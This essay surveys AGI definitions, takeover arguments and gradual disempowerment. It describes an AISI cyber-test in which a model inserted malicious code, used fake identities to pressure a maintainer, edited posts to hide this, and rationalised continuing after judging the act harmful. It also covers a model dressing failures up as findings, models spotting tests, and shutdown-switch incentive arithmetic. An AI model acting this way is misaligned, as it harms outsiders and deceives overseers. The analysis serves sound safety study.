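
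Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October round. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The one clear success was that Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt. Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it.

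The November round included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's benchmark index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their index scores are similar. Two Claude models met the contractor standard for analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

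A model can average 82% without passing any task, because a pass requires meeting every requirement. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 14% of the time. At 65%, it would do so about 1% of the time.

Epoch's employees are specialists, and most adults would also fail these tasks, so the result can't refute a claim that a model matches the median person. But it is evidence against claims that models can replace skilled workers, at least in unsupervised research.

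The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it, the best AI agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Each model had up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. Even so, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce a polished picture of a redesigned bathroom, and the picture it submitted had little to do with its crude 3D model.

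Two equally good professionals would each match or beat the other at least half the time. A rate of 15.8% is well below that, but it is more than six times the rate less than a year earlier, and the models released since July may do considerably better.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, uses a more generous definition and asks whether Fable 5.2 is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He answers "almost". From a single prompt, the model turned a tiny keyboard into a game console and wrote six games for it. It also rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version of the course was accurate but joyless, and the second was childish. Fable 5.2 fixed each fault within minutes of being told about it but detected none of them by itself.

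Mollick's definition leaves out physical work, where progress has been rapid from a low base. On the robot benchmarks in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% between August and November. General-purpose language models now rank first and second, ahead of systems designed to control robots. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

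### Eight definitions applied

The table applies eight definitions to the strongest public systems of late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. It uses older models where nobody has published results for these two. "Published" means a source reached the verdict. "Inferred" means the verdict comes only from comparing the definition's wording with the evidence.

| Definition | Verdict | Main evidence | Unmeasured | Status |
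|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud: usable in nearly any industrial or military work that needs human intelligence | no | most real-robot tasks unsolved | whole factory or military operations | inferred |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | no | 15.8% of freelance projects; no passes at Epoch | most occupations; newer models on freelance work | published doubts about GPT-6 Astra, from Johnson in Information Age; inferred for later models |
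| Levels of AGI: percentile among skilled adults on most mental tasks | level 1, possibly 2 | strong at mathematics and code, below professionals on most freelance projects | percentiles on an agreed set of tasks | published for 2023 models; inferred for today's |
| Cattell-Horn-Carroll: mastery of ten human abilities | no for GPT-5, open for later models | GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage | the ten abilities in the newest models | published for GPT-5; later verdict inferred |
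| Chollet: learns new skills as efficiently as people | not established | fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels | practice during training; open-ended problems | published for GPT-6 Astra by ARC Prize; inferred for later models |
| Bostrom's superintelligence: far above the best human minds in practically every field | no | weaker than Epoch's staff and most of the freelancers | wisdom and social skills | inferred |
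| Roden: acts outside human society | no | people build, power and repair the machines | how long a system could maintain itself | published for earlier AI; inferred for today's |
| Negarestani: answers for its reasons and can revise its aims | open | models argue in public language but often miss their own faults | whether they revise related claims consistently | inferred |

Of these verdicts, the one under the Levels of AGI is most likely to change with the choice of tasks. A strong model may well match the median skilled adult and count as level 2 if most of the tasks resemble Mollick's, but it stays at level 1 if they resemble the freelance projects.

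Today's systems most clearly fall short of Roden's and Bostrom's definitions. Roden's doesn't depend on test scores. The models fail Bostrom's because they still do worse than ordinary professionals in many fields, and the Navier–Stokes proof shows extraordinary ability only in mathematics.

Negarestani's test is harder to apply, because a model can comply with a complaint without seeing that the complaint is justified. Fable 5.2 accepted Mollick's criticism of the Auden course and changed its work, somewhat as Kanzi learns to do when Sue objects.

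### Which disagreements a measurement could settle

Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether a system is AGI, because Agüera y Arcas judges it by what it can do and Bach by how much it needed in order to learn to do it. Whether AGI requires a body or goals of its own also depends on how one defines the term, as does most of the disagreement between Chen and colleagues and Chollet.

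To find out whether the newest models can do most paid work to an acceptable standard, researchers would need to run them on the freelance projects again and on tasks from many more occupations, including enough physical jobs for the result to bear on Gubrud's definition. A second professional should also do each project independently, to show how often competent people match one another. Humans would still have to grade the work, because when the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%.

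Testing the newest models' memory would take much longer than grading them on the other nine abilities. Someone could teach a model a new procedure, give it other work for several weeks, and then ask it to use the procedure without rereading the lesson.

Efficient learning is harder to measure from outside. Companies would have to disclose how much similar material their models had trained on, or testers would have to invent new kinds of task and count how much practice people and machines each need. To test for Goertzel's creative spark, experts could compare research problems chosen by models and by people, without knowing which were which, and then track which ones led to results.

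Even Negarestani's definition allows a partial test. If a model accepts that one of its claims is false, testers can check whether it also withdraws the conclusions that depended on that claim, including those it reached days earlier in a different conversation.

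## Does greater intelligence bring control over people?

No public AI system yet meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but many people who work on AI expect one within a few years. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides their outlook into three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Someone could accept all three and still expect people to stay in charge of superintelligent machines, because a machine would also need a motive and the means to take control.

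### The gorilla comparison

In his 2014 book, Bostrom observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and argued that humanity's fate could similarly come to depend on a superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but this has not protected them. They lost their forests mostly because people wanted the land for farms and mines, not because people hated them.

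The comparison with gorillas shows that a more intelligent species can end up in control, but that intelligence alone is not enough. An unarmed person alone in a forest has no power over a gorilla. For most of our species' roughly 300,000 years, people with brains much like ours were little threat to gorillas. They became a threat after many generations had built up farming, weapons and states.

A machine that starts with much of what people have written, and can run as thousands of copies, might acquire such advantages much faster. But at first people would control all the farms, weapons and states. People also have a chance to design the machine, test it and keep a way to turn it off, which gorillas never had with human beings.

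### Why a machine might want power

The usual argument that a machine would seek power combines two ideas that Bostrom named in 2012. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine could have curing cancer as its only final goal, or counting grains of sand. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as the goal of being stupid.

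Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals call for many of the same means. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described these means in 2008, including staying in operation, improving one's own abilities, gaining resources, and keeping one's final goal from changing. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Nobody has to give it a survival instinct, because it "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

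A little arithmetic shows why the goal itself hardly matters. Suppose a machine gets value $V$ from finishing its task and nothing from failing. If it leaves its off switch alone, people turn it off too early with probability $s$. If it tries to disable the switch, people catch it and stop it with probability $c$. Its expected values are

$$(1-s)V \quad\text{and}\quad (1-c)V,$$

so it does better by disabling the switch whenever $c$ is smaller than $s$. The value $V$ cancels out, and the result is the same for coffee, cancer cures and paperclips.

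By the same arithmetic, a machine that faces a 10% chance of being turned off gains by interfering with the switch only if people would catch it less than 10% of the time. Good monitoring can therefore remove the incentive, though a much more intelligent machine might find ways around it. The calculation assumes that the machine does not value leaving the switch alone for its own sake.

### One machine in charge of everything

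Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world government could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligence that got far enough ahead of everyone else.

How far one AI system could get ahead of its rivals depends on whether there is an intelligence explosion. Suppose two companies' systems double in ability at the same rate, and one company is three months ahead. Its system would be about 1.2 times as able as its rival's if ability doubles every year, but about 8,000 times as able if ability doubles every week. Rivals could probably still restrain the leader in the slow case, but they might not have time in the fast one.

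People could lose control even without a singleton. Several machines might compete for the world's resources while all ignoring what people want.

### The bleakest version

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system succeeds at its tasks, and nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers. The system may come to pursue, very persistently, outcomes its trainers did not intend.

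Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who love sweet food and invent sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence could end up with goals just as remote from its training, and very few such goals would be best served by keeping people alive and free. Even without hating anyone, it could come into conflict with people if its goals required the same land and energy.

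They do not claim to know how the machine would win. A person playing the chess program Stockfish can expect to lose without being able to predict its moves. They add that people might get only one attempt, because safety methods tested on machines too weak to take over would have to work the first time on one that could.

Written out in full, the case for a takeover is roughly this:

1. People will build a superintelligence.
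2. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal.
3. With present methods, its goal will probably not be one that keeps people in charge.
4. For almost any other goal, it would help the machine to survive, gain resources and stop people from interfering.
5. If a superintelligence tried to take control, it would succeed.
6. So people will probably lose control to a superintelligence.

Despite its fame, the orthogonality thesis establishes only that a superintelligence could have a dangerous goal. By the same reasoning, one could also be as kind as anyone might want. The claim that a bad goal is likely comes from the premise about training methods.

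The chess comparison is also weaker than it looks, because both sides in chess start with the same pieces. If Stockfish started with only its king and pawns, a competent amateur would beat it. A superintelligence would plan far better than people, but whether it gained control over them would also depend on the resources it started with.

### Do the premises use one meaning of "intelligence"?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the Eindhoven philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) think the argument for existential risk from AI depends on an ambiguity. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

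Müller and Cannon use "general intelligence" to mean the kind people have, and a superintelligence would have more of it. It includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether the task matters. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Instrumental intelligence is only skill at finding means to a given goal, which is close to what Legg and Hutter's formula measures. Müller and Cannon compare it to the skill of a foot soldier who finds clever ways to carry out an order, whereas a general needs general intelligence to keep working out what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war.

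Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Today's Go programs are superhuman but harmless because they never consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, the new program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think of all this would never think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They call the line between the two kinds of thought arbitrary.

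In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but he does not expect reflection to change them. If a machine whose goal is to make paperclips were asked whether it should care about ecosystems instead, it could compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would lead to. Switching would usually lead to fewer, so the machine would keep its original goal.

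Häggström describes an exception in which a machine that aims to maximize paperclips changes its goal. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the first machine agrees, the second will build and maintain a mountain of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The first machine calculates that agreeing will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal in order to serve the old one.

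He answers that a Go machine can consider a thought without accepting it. Greater intelligence makes people less likely to believe that the moon is made of cheese, because the claim is false. Similarly, if "bad" just means "leads to fewer wins at Go", a Go machine that considers whether killing everyone is bad in itself will correctly conclude that it is not.

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Would superintelligent AI be out of human control? | Can any level of intelligence go with any goal? |
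|---|---|---|
| General, including judgement about goals (Müller and Cannon) | yes | probably not, since the machine could reject a bad goal |
| Instrumental, within a fixed task (Müller and Cannon) | doubtful, since a Go program never looks beyond the board | yes |
| Instrumental, applied to the whole world (Häggström) | yes | yes, unless objective moral truths would change the machine's goal |

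Häggström takes the exception in the last row seriously. His reply would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but does not rule it out. Even if they do, humans might not be safe. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might have a duty to replace human bodies with matter arranged to feel more pleasure.

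Häggström is right on the narrow question of meanings. A machine would need enormous intelligence to judge whether each thing in the world would help it win, but that skill need not lead it to ask whether winning is worth it. Müller and Cannon, like Negarestani, need to explain why a machine that could question its goal would be motivated by the answer. The two discuss moral insight without moral motivation, but they treat it as an extra assumption that their opponents would have to defend.

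His reply assumes that the machine has a single, stable final goal. He admits that this makes his argument slightly circular, because a machine that abandoned paperclips for something worthier would, on his account, never have had paperclips as its final goal. People don't seem to have such a goal, and a machine trained on human text may not either. Häggström also reports a suggestion from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong that reflection might lead machines to one of a limited number of final goals, depending on where they started. Engineers would then need to start them near a good one.

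Neither side argues much for the claim that a superintelligence would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon accept it, and Häggström traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control".

### Can people withhold power from a clever machine?

The best-developed objection to that claim is in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They object to both hopeful and frightening accounts that treat AI as something like a separate species. They expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, and they count both as normal technologies. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

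In their view, the danger comes from power, meaning the ability to change the world, and intelligence is only one source of power. A program that writes excellent battle plans does not control an army unless someone puts it in command of one. Companies, courts and governments can limit which accounts a system may use, require a person to approve its decisions, audit its work and keep a way to shut it down. A system will also have to perform well in less important jobs before it gets an important one, and one that pursued its goals in foolish, destructive ways would not advance.

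Bostrom had already described a machine that could pass such a trial. It would behave well while it was weak, because it predicted that people would otherwise stop it, and would change its behaviour once they no longer could. A long record of good conduct would therefore not show how the machine would act after that point.

The other common answer is that competition pushes institutions to hand over power even when they would prefer to keep it. Suppose two firms each decide whether a person must approve what their AI system does. The table shows one firm's profit in millions of dollars.

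| | Rival requires approval | Rival lets its system act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Firm requires approval | 3 | 1 |
| Firm lets its system act alone | 4 | 2 |

Each firm earns 1 million more by dropping approval, whatever its rival does. So both drop it and earn 2 million each, although they would have earned 3 million each if both had kept it.

Institutions can resist this pressure. With the same numbers, a fine of more than 1 million for dropping approval would reverse the decision, and so would accidents that cost the firm more than that on average. Such deterrents should work best where failures are quick, obvious and expensive to whoever caused them, as in aviation, and worst where other people bear the losses or the damage appears years later. Rival states are even harder to restrain than rival firms because no higher authority can fine them, so Gubrud's fear of an arms race remains relevant.

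In the share trading that Hayles studied, competition removed people from individual trades, but the exchange kept the power to halt the market. If enough institutions gave up such powers, the result could be gradual disempowerment without a takeover.

In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with another AI researcher, Rishi Bommasani (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They still hold that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in AI will. They use "technological determinism" for the view that superintelligence will sweep such limits aside. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and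 on open-ended ones. That gap matters for control because governing a country is a highly open-ended task.

Kapoor and colleagues want many defences against AI risks, including alignment, and they regard society's resilience as the most neglected. They also write that existing institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. So although institutions can withhold power from machines, whether they will depends on reforms that have mostly not happened yet. Slow change gives people time to notice a mistake, but they may not correct it, and power could still pass to machines over forty years.

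### A model that acted against outsiders

A test in July 2026 produced some evidence for both sides. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI models could attack computer networks, using a simulated network with a hidden piece of data to find. To see the models' full abilities, AISI gave them access to the open internet and turned off the developers' filters against dangerous requests. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models.

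According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models acted against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

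Nobody had told the model either to deceive people or not to. AISI concluded that it was trying to finish its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but the model behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) then replayed the worst case in a simulation with no internet connection, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Models on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the situation.

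With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But when it carried on working instead of answering, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs after the researchers explicitly told it not to. Several other models also often continued after giving the right answer, though for some of them the mismatch between answer and action nearly disappeared when the researchers changed the question.

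Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated, citing evidence such as a file that many human programmers use with AI assistants. All of its clearly invalid arguments supported carrying on. The researchers think the motive was probably to complete the task, but they had little information about the model's training, and most of their evidence comes from what the models wrote.

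The findings are relevant to Müller and Cannon's question about moral insight without moral motivation. A model that correctly states that an action would harm a real person, and then does it, at least produces the words of moral insight without acting on them. This shows that engineers can't rely on a model's good answers about ethics to govern what it does in the middle of a long task, though it doesn't show that Mythos 5 understood the harm as a person would.

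The test also modestly supports instrumental convergence. The task was only to find some data, but the model tried to get accounts, access and human cooperation in order to do so. It did not pursue everything on Omohundro's list, however. AISI found no attempt to break out of the sealed test environment or attack the institute's own systems, and no sign of a goal beyond the task.

The episode is much weaker evidence about lasting control. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of its security team receiving an alert, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But the activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. It also admitted that it hadn't reconsidered open internet access quickly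 enough as models improved. So an institution that studies such dangers had granted more power than it should have, and then took it back.

Mythos 5 is far from a superintelligence, so its failure is weak evidence of whether a superintelligence would fail. The invalid arguments may be a more worrying sign for the future, because misconduct that looks legitimate is harder to catch and so more likely to succeed. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed similar conduct in another incident, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

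In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it didn't try, the reason was mostly practical obstacles. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, tried in 0.3% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. This could be a great improvement in conduct, but the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the decline came from better values and how much from better detection of tests. They also could not rule out that models behave differently outside cybersecurity exercises.

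### Evidence that would change minds

People who expect a takeover should become less worried if newer models keep to the limits set for them in real work, when they could break those limits and have no reason to suspect a test. This would probably not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, who think good behaviour in weak systems is little evidence of how strong ones will behave. They would find it more reassuring if researchers could read a model's goals from its internal workings and correctly predict its behaviour in situations unlike any in its training. Their position is hard to test in any other way before a superintelligence exists.

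Narayanan and Kapoor would have reason to reconsider if an AI system kept power after its operators tried to take it away. An agent that copied itself to computers outside its owners' control, paid for them with money it earned, and kept running for months would be strong evidence against their view. It would also be strong evidence if important industries stopped requiring human approval and then found they could not afford to bring it back. A company could test whether it can take power back from its own AI agents by withdrawing all their permissions without warning, then measuring how long the agents took to stop and how much the company lost.

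An experiment could also test the dispute between Häggström and the two philosophers, Müller and Cannon. Researchers could train several systems with different final goals, give each one time and reason to reflect on its goal, and observe what it did next. If the more capable systems moved towards similar and considerate goals from very different starting points, Müller and Cannon's expectation would be much more plausible. Häggström's view would gain support if each system instead used its greater ability to defend its original goal. The researchers would have to vary the training text as well as the goals, because systems trained on the same text might agree for that reason alone.

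## Could people lose their say without a takeover?

People could lose control of their future even if no machine tried to seize it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and religions need people to pass them on. If machines filled these roles better or more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to give people what they want.

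On this account, people influence institutions explicitly, by voting, striking or boycotting, and implicitly, because an institution that depends on people would harm itself by ruining them. A government that let its workers starve would soon run out of revenue, whatever rights its constitution guaranteed. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit influence may matter more, and that we overlook it because every society so far has needed people to function.

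Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Explicit and implicit influence keep them that way.
3. Both kinds of influence weaken as machines replace human labour and thought.
4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
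5. A loss of influence over one institution makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. If enough institutions drift in this way, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may even struggle to survive.

None of these steps requires a superintelligence. An employer can replace its accountants with an accounting program, and a school can replace its tutors with a tutoring program. Machines only have to compete well in enough roles, and a collection of specialised programs could do that without any one of them counting as AGI.

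### Work and spending

Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of American national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A shop sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because they work. If machines did the work, people would lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence as customers.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. A machine that could do almost any mental work would leave them far fewer tasks to move to. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model, based on work by economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. In that model, a few years of rising wages would not be evidence that workers were safe.

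Several pressures push firms to replace people with machines. A firm that keeps people checking every decision may lose to one that doesn't. Copying a program is quicker than training a human expert. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and obey safety rules for people, but have few equivalent obligations for machines. Students and companies may stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the replacement more likely.

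Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of economic power shrinks, though they may grow richer. For example, if a family's wealth grows by 3% a year in an economy that grows by 30%, after 20 years the family is 1.8 times as rich but its share of the economy has fallen by 99%. Absolute disempowerment means that people can't meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

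### Culture without human hosts

Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would eventually run out of believers, which limits how harmful a culture can become. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls this a great point. Cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, but would not have to if AI made human labour obsolete.

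Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example of a cultural pattern that machines help to spread. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became moody and hostile and called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, but the pattern persists partly because machines can reproduce it easily.

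Human culture could flourish and still lose influence. Many Indigenous artists in North America use modern tools to make more elaborate work and reach wider audiences, but their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. Machines could similarly give people better stories, tutors and companions while people shaped less and less of the culture as a whole. An AI companion can offer unlimited patience, so people might choose it over human company.

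### Governments and the example of oil

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, which makes even dictators careful. Machines that took over policing and surveillance would remove that restraint and might help a government stop protests before they began.

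Workers lose leverage over a government as it relies less on taxing their wages. If wage taxes supply 80% of its revenue, a strike by half the workforce threatens 40% of that revenue. If taxes on profits from machines later supply 95% and wage taxes only 5%, the same strike threatens 2.5%.

Oil states are the closest historical comparison. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that lives on income such as oil revenue and has little need to tax its citizens. Its citizens tend to take less part in politics, and its rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that live on AI profits to become less responsive to their citizens for the same reason.

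Oil states are good evidence that the pressure on self-government exists, but poor evidence of how strong it would be with AI. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. So revenue that doesn't depend on citizens need not end self-government where strong institutions came first, and many rich countries would start in Norway's position. But AI could create more pressure than oil does. Oil replaces only taxes, while AI might replace even the human soldiers and clerks that the richest oil monarch still needs. Oil states also trade with countries that depend on their own citizens, and their people can sometimes move there. That outside support would disappear if every state stopped needing people at about the same time.

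### How one loss leads to another

These institutions might correct each other, since governments regulate markets and public opinion influences governments, but the same connections can also carry harmful influence. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that make further replacement easier.

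Some remedies would also ease one part of the problem while making another worse. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people could afford food and housing, but they would depend on the government for that income, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes. A government that protected its citizens from manipulative AI content would gain more power over what they read. Giving voters more direct power would help against an unresponsive government, but it would make the state more vulnerable to a manipulated public.

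Making each AI system obey its user would not prevent any of this, because a system that faithfully serves a firm also serves the firm's incentives. A manager asks an obedient system to cut costs, and it recommends replacing the staff. A minister asks another for a budget that relies less on unpopular income taxes, and a lonely man asks a third for company every evening. All three get what they asked for, although none of them wanted a society that has no use for people.

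### Property, votes and helpful machines

Kulveit and colleagues respond to the most obvious objection, that people would still own things, with an example from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example applies less to someone who owns a share of every company, since that person would gain from new industries as well as old ones, but most people own very little. Property rights also depend on enforcement, and Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have considered the possibility that people could become too weak to defend theirs.

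People would also keep their votes and laws. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less, because politicians might rely on AI systems to propose, draft and explain laws. They underrate voting. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments in many democracies court them because they vote in large numbers. Influence through voting can evidently survive without much economic usefulness. It is unclear whether it would survive if almost nobody were economically useful, since today's pensioners have working relatives who care about them and expect to retire themselves.

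One objection is that well-designed AI assistants might warn people about the danger and help them act together. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this objection, and their proposals include AI delegates that represent people's interests and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. Such help would be most useful where people don't see what is happening. It would be less useful where they see it but still gain by going along, unless the assistants also made binding agreements easier to negotiate. Countries that limited AI could fall behind those that didn't, so Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a favorable commentary on the paper, likewise identifies no good solution.

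The incentives to replace people would operate at any speed of adoption, so an argument about gradual change could still hold if adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Another critique, *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions the argument's assumption that institutions now serve people well enough for feedback to correct their mistakes. If they don't, remedies that depend on that feedback may fail. The essay also describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo that adds a mechanism in which institutions delegate more to machines because people are less efficient, human abilities decline from lack of use, and people become less able to resist further delegation.

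*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people decline. The assumption needs a defence, because advanced chips require skilled workers, reliable power and peaceful trade. It is more of a problem for Kasirzadeh, who describes many smaller harms weakening society until some event makes it collapse, than for Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario could include a booming economy.

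*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a scenario of gradual disempowerment as a flowchart. Capable AI leads to widespread use, which displaces workers, who then can't afford to survive. The paper classes the risk as unintentional and caused by many agents, so much of the effort to manage it has to come after AI systems are in use. A guaranteed income would prevent the last step in this scenario. The version by Kulveit and colleagues is harder to stop, because people could lose political influence while still receiving the income.

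The weakest step in the argument is the one from lost influence to extinction. A hugely productive machine economy could feed everyone with a tiny fraction of its output, so a little remaining influence or goodwill might be enough to keep people alive. But rich countries could end extreme poverty today at a small cost, and they have not done so. Kulveit and colleagues also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal estimate is a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction.

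### What has happened at work

Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports 2025 figures from a Gallup survey of 23,068 employed adults, which give some idea of how quickly American workplaces are adopting AI.

| How often employees use AI in their work | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 10% | 16% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 32% |
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 53% |

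Daily use of AI grew by more than half in a year, but 47% of employees never used it or used it less than a few times a year. These figures support the view that adoption takes time. They don't measure AI's influence. An employee can get help with a memo without losing any say, and a program that decides a bank's loans might matter a great deal even if no employee uses it daily.

Jobs are closer to the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and the group RAISE US. The study found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million, or 4.5%, fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million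 jobs.

The study found that employers were cutting back on hiring more than they were laying people off. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, but it hardly changed across the broader economy. This pattern is consistent with AI being a cause, and also with the loss of skills that Kulveit and colleagues fear, since people who never get a first job can't gain the skills they need for later ones.

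The cause remains uncertain. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Industries that use AI widely may also be the ones that hired too many people in 2021, so comparing them with the rest of the economy does not separate the effect of AI from the effect of overhiring. According to the Burning Glass Institute's subtitle for the study, AI is also opening new routes between jobs for people who can reach them. Even if AI caused the entire gap, more than 95% of the predicted jobs would still exist.

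### What has happened in conversations

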